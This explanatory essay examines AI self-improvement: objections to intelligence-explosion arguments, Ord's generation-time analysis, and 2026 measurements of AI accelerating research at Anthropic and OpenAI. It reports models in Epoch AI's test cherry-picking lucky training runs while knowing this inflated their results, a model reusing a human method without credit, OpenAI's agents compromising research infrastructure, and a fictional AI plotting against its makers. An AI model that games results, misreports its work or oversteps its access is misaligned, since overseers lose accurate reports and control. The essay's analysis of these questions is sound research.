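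### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that explosive growth would last long enough to matter. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will become smarter faster and faster until it is many times more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks its supporters should provide correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Between 1971 and 2014, researchers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the end, keeping that pace took about 18 times as much research as at the start. Research productivity has fallen similarly in drug development and farming. Thorstad argues that clever machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from who works on them.

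Growth models already include that difficulty as β, though, and his chip example is less discouraging than it sounds. In those 43 years, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in the number of transistors, far more than the one needed for acceleration. On those figures, if chips had been able to do their own research, their progress would have sped up even as research productivity fell.

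Thorstad separately objects that more transistors don't make a computer proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If intelligence grows like that, an explosion in an AI's efficiency might feel much less dramatic to its users.

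The usual answer is that the loop doesn't require each AI to become proportionally more intelligent. If each AI researcher needs half the computation, the same hardware can run twice as many, even if none of them is any smarter. A reader of *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the hypothesis by Tom Davidson and a co-author, objected that copies of one AI don't bring the new ideas and training that new hires bring. The co-author replied by imagining copies of Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The copies could retrain and learn different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring eventually has to take less talented people. The reader accepted that a few Avas would help, but thought a company full of them would share all her biases.

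Thorstad's remaining objections are about bottlenecks and physical limits, such as the time, money and energy needed to build chip factories. Forethought's model doesn't require new factories because it holds the supply of chips fixed, but its results then depend on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine.

Thorstad's strongest objections are to the philosophical arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person let him design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, can't show that the returns will continue through many generations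 of machines. He similarly objects that Bostrom's examples of rapid improvement are often plausible but don't show that it would continue. The later models at least estimate how returns change, though many of their inputs are guesses.

*Rebooting the singularity* separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad leaves some room for the weak version, writing that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". At the recent rate, three years of progress in one would increase effective compute a thousandfold. Whether that is a small enough step depends on how much more an AI can do with a thousand times the effective compute, which the growth models don't include.

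## Which steps of self-improvement take hours, and which take months?

An improvement can speed up research only after somebody builds it into a working AI, but most of these growth models treat the effect as immediate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time needed to go once around such a feedback loop the "generation time", a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that this neglected number largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

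His everyday example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps that are usually too short to notice. AI research has the same kind of loop, but its steps can last months or years.

### From seconds to decades

In the fastest loop Ord describes, an AI redesigns its scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools. This can take seconds and doesn't change the model itself. Designing better pretraining takes months. Ord estimates that it would take decades to develop a new way of making chips, such as a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

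He also lists fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples, but he doesn't say how long it takes. Recent experiments suggest it takes hours. In one run described in *PostTrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 raised a small Google model's coding score from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes. More than half of that time went on a first attempt that timed out 38% of the way through.

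*Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a faster case, in which researchers fine-tuned a larger model on 229 customer-support conversations that Claude Opus 5.5 had handled successfully. Training took 4 hours and 25 minutes on one chip. Afterwards the model solved 100 of 114 test tasks, up from 31. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents one chip and ten hours for the whole process, from planning and preparing data to training and testing.

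None of these AIs improved itself, though. The models they trained were small, and the customer-support model learned from a model that could already do the job. A frontier model fine-tuning itself would have no better model to copy, and it would probably need far more chips.

The quick loops also run out of things to improve. Ord thinks an AI that kept redesigning its own scaffold might make some gains, but would be very unlikely to take off while the model inside stayed the same. A newly pretrained model would presumably give the quick loops more to improve, so the slow loops would matter most over a long period.

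### Why infinity needs ever shorter loops

Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1, and each trip around the loop adds the square of its current ability. If this happened continuously, ability would follow dA/dt = A², with time measured in loops, and would become infinite just as the first loop was due to finish. In separate steps it goes:

**1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …**

If each loop takes three months, the AI has only doubled its ability by the time the continuous curve reaches infinity, and it ends the year at 1,806 times its starting ability. The sixth loop takes it past ten trillion times, which would be extremely fast progress but still finite.

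If every loop of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into any period, even if the loops get shorter. With a minimum of a day, for example, no more than 365 fit into a year. Each loop adds a finite amount, however large, so the total gain over the period is also finite.

Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when two conditions both hold:

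- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains, added together, eventually exceed any limit.

Loops that each take half as long as the last satisfy the Zeno condition. Loops lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on shrink too slowly to satisfy it, because their total length grows slowly but without limit. A constant gain of 1 per loop is enough, provided the loops shrink fast enough.

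If each loop doubles an AI's ability, and the first five take 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 weeks, the AI is 32 times as capable after 31 weeks as at the start. If the loops kept halving in length, its ability would be infinite by week 32. If a loop can't take less than a week, there is time for 21 more before the end of the year. The AI would then be 67 million times as capable as at the start, and its ability would keep doubling every week.

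So ruling out infinite ability doesn't rule out much else. Ord gives two extreme examples to show how sharp the mathematical boundary is, and they also show how little it may matter in the first few days. In the first, the loops last 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a day and so on, and each multiplies the AI's current ability, A, by 2^A. Its ability never reaches infinity. In the second, the loops shrink slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n^1.01 days, but the nth loop adds only 1/n to the AI's ability. That ability reaches infinity after about 101 days. If both AIs start with an ability of 1, a little over two days later the first AI's ability is a number 620 digits long, while the second's has roughly tripled.

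*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar speed limit with a different model. It defines a reproduction number, R, which compares how much a gain in AI ability helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Gains build on one another when R is above 1. Even with unlimited research effort, a small extra gain can grow by a factor of at most R in each development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the gain can grow at most about fivefold in a year. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle or a higher R.

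### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is likely, and sketches what an explosion might look like with one:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at roughly the pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter. Growth is now faster than exponential, because the growth rate itself is rising.
3. The loops can't get any shorter. If each still improves AI by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
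4. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

In the 16-week example, the second phase is over after 31 weeks, and the weekly doublings that follow belong to the third.

Waiting for experiments could set a minimum time for each cycle of self-improvement, and Genewein and colleagues expect experiments to keep getting larger. Developers also have to test what they build. If every new model had a 24-hour review like the one Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, no cycle that produced a new model could take less than a day. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that checking may require more resources as AI improves, and that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

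The ceiling on self-improvement could be well below the greatest possible intelligence. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack whole kinds of knowledge, such as what people know but never put into words. A superintelligence at the end of an explosion could therefore have serious weaknesses.

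### Would retraining block an explosion?

In 2025, training a leading model took about three months. Tom Davidson concluded in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that such a wait in every generation would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it.

He estimates that AI software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. The developer can achieve this with one more doubling in efficiency, by training an equally capable model with half the computation instead of a better model with the same amount. The pace then doubles after six software doublings rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If progress accelerated much faster, so that one doubling would have been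 enough, retraining would raise the number to two.

The delay was larger when Davidson simulated an explosion in a spreadsheet. He assumed that AI had just taken over all AI research and that software was already improving about ten times faster than in 2025. The table gives the number of months until the model reaches infinity, a result he didn't take literally.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run lasts 30 days | First training run lasts 100 days |
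|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes such a difference here because the explosion starts while training runs are still long, whereas the 20% estimate assumes that developers have been shortening them all along. Retraining would therefore delay a sudden takeoff more than one that people had expected and prepared for.

Davidson thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already shrunk to a month or less. A very fast takeoff would still be possible if there were large gains from improvements that don't require retraining, such as better scaffolds and more efficient ways to run a model. He called the work a rough research note, and its conclusions depend on developers being able to shorten training by spreading it over more chips at once.

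Ord's theorem is another reason not to take the infinities in the table literally, since they require training times to shrink towards zero. Ord expects training times to stop shrinking at some minimum. But that minimum would matter most near the end of the curve, and a great deal could happen before then.

### What fits into a day, a month or a year

The table shows how many times each loop could run if every round started as soon as the previous one finished. The counts are based on an assumed 30 seconds per scaffold redesign and on fine-tuning times measured on small models.

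| Loop | One round | First day | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the scaffold | 30 seconds | 2,880 | 86,400 | About a million |
| Fine-tuning | 4.4 to 10 hours | 2 to 5 | 72 to 163 | About 900 to 2,000 |
| Pretraining a new model | 3 months | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Inventing a new way to make chips | Decades | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts for scaffolds are especially likely to be too high. An AI can write a new scaffold in seconds, but it then has to test the scaffold on enough tasks to know whether it is better, and after a few thousand attempts there may be little left to gain.

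On the first day, a superintelligence could improve its scaffold, do a few rounds of fine-tuning and start more copies of itself. Genewein and colleagues think an operator could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. That would be a big boost, but the operator couldn't repeat it every day.

Vinge's hundred hours would be enough for 10 to 22 rounds of fine-tuning, but not for a three-month pretraining run. The Omega Team's AI, Prometheus, would need even faster steps to reach its fifth version in five hours. If each version needed a full retraining on the same chips, fitting a 100-day run into an hour would take a 2,400-fold gain in efficiency, or about 11 doublings that made training faster without making Prometheus smarter. The story makes more sense if most of its early gains came from changes that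 didn't require retraining.

In the first month, the model could be fine-tuned dozens of times, perhaps enough to get most of the improvement that fine-tuning can give one model. A new pretraining run could finish only if the developer had already cut pretraining time to 30 days or less. A run that was under way before the superintelligence started could also finish, but the superintelligence's predecessors would have made most of the design choices.

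The first year is long enough for about four full retrainings, or more if each made the next one shorter. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives in September and its successor goes into use in November, a somewhat shorter gap than the three months per generation in the table. The total gain over the year depends heavily on how much each generation improves. Four generations would multiply an AI's ability by 16 if each doubled it, and by 10,000 if each increased it tenfold. New chip designs for existing factories might also help, but inventing a new manufacturing process would take far longer than a year unless AI could shorten the work enormously.

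### Why measurement can't settle what comes next

Ord gives two reasons why it may be impossible to tell from data gathered at the start of an intelligence explosion where it is heading.

One is that whether growth reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, and returns measured over a few months cover only a small part of that. Strong returns may fade, and a weak period may come before a much stronger one. He therefore regards rising returns as only limited evidence for an explosion. Even an accelerating trend can be ambiguous. Suppose AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next, and so on, with the rate rising by 10 percentage points each month. The usual growth equation would suggest that ability is heading for infinity, but ability would grow about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite.

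The problem is worse when the measured value is close to the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that each extra point on an index of AI test results would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9% since AI coding agents were launched. That figure has been rising, but even if it passes 15%, it could fall back.

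Fast progress doesn't prove that a feedback loop is strong, either. Burtsev points out that a company can speed up simply by buying more chips, while a newly self-amplifying loop may at first be too slow to notice.

Ord's other reason is that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the apparent shape of progress depends on the scale. A chess player's strength determines their odds of winning, and their Elo rating is based on the logarithm of that strength. If a chess program's strength doubled every year, its odds against a fixed opponent would grow exponentially, but its Elo rating would rise linearly, by about 120 points a year. This weakens Thorstad's point about linear gains in chess, since the same gains can look exponential on another reasonable scale.

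General measures of AI have the same problem. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task an AI can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a person. It has been growing exponentially, while the index used by Cunningham and colleagues has risen more linearly. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the two show essentially the same progress on different scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself. He writes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

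The research group Epoch AI tried to find the shape of recent progress by fitting eight curves, including a straight line and one that reaches infinity, to four measures. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports clear acceleration in three of the measures, but several accelerating curves fitted each of them well. A straight line fitted the fourth measure best. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90% on the combined index but 40% on time horizons.

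If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, so switching between a linear and a logarithmic scale can't create or remove an infinity. But some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite even if the machine's reliability only rises from 99.9% to 100%. He thinks time horizons are somewhat similar. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

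The same caution applies to growth models that measure algorithmic efficiency, because even with unlimited effective compute, an AI might remain mediocre at tasks whose answers nobody can score well.

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. Those figures wouldn't measure how much each generation improved, but they would be in units everyone agrees on.

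### Ten times faster would be enough

Self-improvement could still be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Toby Ord thinks it probably won't cause one, though he finds one credible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview recorded in July 2026. But in his paper he warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous, bringing ten years of progress at the human pace every year.

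Safety research and public debate might not speed up nearly as much. People would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones replaced them. A single AI with bad goals could pass those goals on to every later generation. At ten times the usual pace, AI would make almost three years of progress in the 105 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its public release of a model of the same class.

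## Has AI begun to speed up AI research, and how good have forecasts been?

AI already speeds up AI research, at least inside the companies with the strongest models. The size of the speedup is hard to establish because those companies hold most of the data, and the clearest evidence comes from tasks that are easy to score. Still, the measurements from the autumn of 2026 are good enough to test some forecasts.

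### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

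The figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

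The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no change in the trend, but he thinks the internal models rule out that reading. When METR included models from all developers, however, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

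Combined figures can also mislead in the other direction. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This combined growth would speed up even if each company's growth rate stayed the same, because OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, making Anthropic a larger share of the total.

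METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR takes no payment from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it depends on them for access. The estimate of the pace is based on published scores and intervals, but we mostly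 have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

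### From a doubling to a tenfold speedup

If overall progress has doubled, the researchers must have sped up by more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose better algorithms provide a share *a* of progress and more training compute provides the rest. If only the algorithms speed up, by a factor *x*, then:

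**overall speedup = (1 − a) + a·x**

For the overall speedup to be 2, *x* has to be 3 if algorithms provide half of progress, and 2.5 if they provide two-thirds. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so she raises her estimate for the present to about 10. By this she means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day outside, which is worth far more than ten times the staff.

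The result is sensitive to *a*, and Anthropic has since given a clue to its value. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have tended to be too high. If algorithms provide four-fifths of progress, *x* needs to be only 2.25, and the labour needed falls from 9 times to about 5.

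Kaplan's account therefore makes the doubling easier to explain without an enormous gain in labour. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may train its released models with modest compute and still need a great deal to find out how to train them.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported gains of about 12 times from its internal models, close to Cotra's 10, but such reports are weak evidence. The Decoder describes an internal survey of 130 employees in March 2026 whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, though Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

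In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people about both speed and value, and they reported a larger gain in speed than in value. The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. A researcher who has an agent make twenty charts in an hour has saved a lot of time on charts, but perhaps only two were needed.

Counting code raises a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers each produced about eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that researchers' total output more than doubled. His argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some colleagues disagree with him.

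Anthropic has also reported that the share of its research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. But AI presumably took over the easiest work first, so automating the last quarter of the work could take much longer than automating the first.

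### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's research staff had worked more hours than their agents. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight-hour day worked by a person.

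Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Fewer people also asked for help in the main technical support channel. This is more convincing evidence than a count of lines of code, since people stop asking for help when they no longer need it. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that it had far more computing power than the year before.

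A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks without any help when those tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching over training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

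These tasks are not a random sample of research work, because researchers presumably hand over what they think an agent can do, and hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers the success rate. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once. Agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning.

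OpenAI's September account also describes safety measures that interrupted the work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down part of its training system, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it further restricted its Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The number of chips assigned to models of that class then fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of those chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore slow work on that model much more than it slows the company's research as a whole.

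### Where AI still fails as a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether an AI could invent something important. Owen and Bye chose a recent human-written paper, which neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen, about a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They asked each model to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave it 3,000 hours of chip time but no internet access.

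GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye gave it 15% after adjusting for the slower training its method caused and excluding gains from outside the rules. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest scores. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

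Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but this helped less than one would expect. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the human method from memory and got the best score of any model, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after a few experiments went badly. Neither fully solved the task, so coming up with ideas can't be the only difficulty.

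Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar result in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions reviewed the results and rejected both.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models scored 65% on average, which is good for AI but would be worryingly low for a colleague.

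### How research can double in speed without an AI researcher

These results conflict less than they first appear to, because METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, while Epoch AI measured what AI can invent alone. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

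The waiting formula for a superintelligence's first days applies here too, with people as the slow part. If AI did 46% of a company's research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go 1.85 times faster, without any AI needing to have an original idea. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, not a share of all research. But it shows that research output could roughly double without anything close to full automation.

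A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over at least nine tenths of people's work, unless it also makes them much faster at the rest. This is hard to reconcile with agents that fail at more than half of tasks lasting a few hours. Either AI helps a great deal even with work it can't finish, or the true gain in labour is closer to the fivefold increase that Kaplan's remark suggests.

Epoch AI's test was also harsher than it looks, because Owen and Bye compared the AIs with a published success. Human researchers try many ideas that fail and publish some of those that work. We don't know how often a human team with 3,000 hours of chip time would match that success. A company can also improve its models through many small gains, such as cleaner data and fewer crashed training runs, and agents are much better at finding those.

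A test from October may soon be out of date, too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. As AI systems reach near-perfect scores on existing tests, evidence will increasingly come from open-ended work, where someone has to judge whether a result is any good.

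### Forecasts that arrived early and late

In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2023, and it has not arrived. His wider range, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. A 25-year range is hard to get wrong, but this one was still informative to readers in 1993 because it ruled out both the next decade and the distant future.

Many of the forecasts that missed in 2026 underestimated AI's effect on research. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. In Epoch AI's first attempt to automate one of its researchers, Anson Ho, the AI failed every task. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. The later test covered more tasks and gave partial marks, so its scores aren't comparable with those from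 the first attempt, but his forecast now looks cautious.

The fastest reversal came on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The low scores in March therefore didn't mean that the ability was years away. But because the same model produced both November scores, the 100% reflects the adapted setup as well as the model's ability.

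*AI 2027* is the most interesting case because Kokotajlo and colleagues made so many detailed predictions. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the whole scenario ran at that pace from its publication in April 2025, Agent-4 would arrive around the end of 2028 instead of in September 2027. The group's forecasters moved their own median forecasts later, then earlier again.

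By November, Mowshowitz was describing METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario. One can check this with the scenario's progress multiplier, which measures only algorithmic progress. In the scenario, that is assumed to be half of AI progress, with chips providing the other half.

| Overall pace compared with before | Implied progress multiplier | When *AI 2027* reaches it |
|---|---|---|
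| 1.3 times | 1.6 | Soon after early 2026 |
| 1.8 times | 2.6 | Late 2026 |
| 2 times | 3 | January 2027 |
| 3 times | 5 | Between March and June 2027 |

A full doubling caused by AI would put Anthropic about three months ahead of the scenario. But if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI's speed-up is 1.8 times and Anthropic is almost exactly on the scenario's schedule. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic were anywhere from several months behind to several months ahead. So the same scenario looked too fast in early 2026 and about right, or too slow, by the autumn, partly because the two comparisons used different measures and partly because progress sped up.

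Companies' forecasts about themselves should be judged separately from other forecasts. OpenAI said in autumn 2025 that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and by its own measurements it did. That is a good record so far, but OpenAI set and defined the target, spent heavily on reaching it and judged the result. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

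### Wrong dates and wrong order

Getting the order of events wrong is worse than getting their dates wrong. Someone who expected AI to speed up research in 2029 would have been three years out, but could otherwise have prepared sensibly. Someone who gets the order wrong may have a plan that depends on a warning that never comes, or that comes after the event it was supposed to warn about.

Several older accounts had the order of developments wrong, such as Vinge's machine that wakes up without useful predecessors and Bostrom's human-level system that has yet to read the internet. In the Sable story, an AI becomes able to prove the Riemann hypothesis and starts to plot against its makers on the same night. In reality, AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, weeks after Epoch AI had found that leading models couldn't invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans. Sable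 is only a story, but many readers would probably have guessed that an AI able to prove the hypothesis could easily invent such a method.

*AI 2027* did better on the order of events. In its scenario, AI speeds up research well before it can replace researchers, which matches what METR found. The scenario has been less accurate about politics. Its committee votes on a slowdown only after Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, exists. Chan and Huamani report that on 12 September 2026, before any company had such a system, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down. METR's assessment then found that Anthropic had been getting faster.

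### Forecasts with nothing to grade

All of these results concern AI that falls short of superintelligence, in companies that people still run. Nobody has observed what happens after that stage, so no forecast about it has been tested. Some people think such forecasts must fail in principle. Even if they can succeed, a forecaster who was right about 2026 has shown skill at a different and easier task.

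That skill is a reason to give the forecasts some weight. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder leads to superintelligence by speeding up AI research, at first 4-fold and eventually more than 50-fold. The early numbers now have some support, but the later ones depend on further steps, including how the AI's goals turn out and what governments do. If there were five such steps, and each had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five happening would be only about a third. A correct forecast of the 2026 speedup would hardly change that chance.

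The surprises of 2026 in proofs, hacking, test scores and research speed were related, because all four improved largely as a result of improvements in the same few models. A forecaster who underestimated those models would have missed on all four because of one mistake. These misses don't justify concluding that forecasts about factories or elections, which depend on many other things, will also turn out too slow.

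Cotra argues that if the acceleration in AI research feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also points out that AI has to help researchers more and more just to sustain the new pace, because they are using up the easy ideas faster. The extrapolation can be checked in November 2027. If Anthropic is still improving its models at about twice the old rate then, AI will have become much more useful to the company's researchers, and the extrapolation will have been wrong.

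## How soon could it change the physical world and the economy?

Moderna took about two days to design its Covid vaccine in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Making the vaccine, giving it to volunteers, waiting to see who fell ill and checking the results took the rest of the year. How much a superintelligence could change outside its data centres depends on how far it can shorten that kind of work and how many machines and people it can get to do it.

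### What thinking can't hurry

Cells in a dish take days or weeks to grow. Animal experiments often take months, and a study of a drug's long-term effects on people can take decades. Concrete needs about 28 days to reach most of its strength, so engineers usually test it then. A container ship takes around a month to sail from China to northern Europe, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

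These waits matter most when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of a three-month animal experiment, and the results of each round determine the next. It will take at least five years, however fast the scientist thinks. A scientist who chose the experiments well enough to need only five rounds would finish in 15 months. If cells in a dish could then replace the animals, with two weeks to a round, five rounds would take ten weeks. Choosing experiments better could help from the first day, but replacing the animals would first require experiments to show that results in the cells predict results in the animals.

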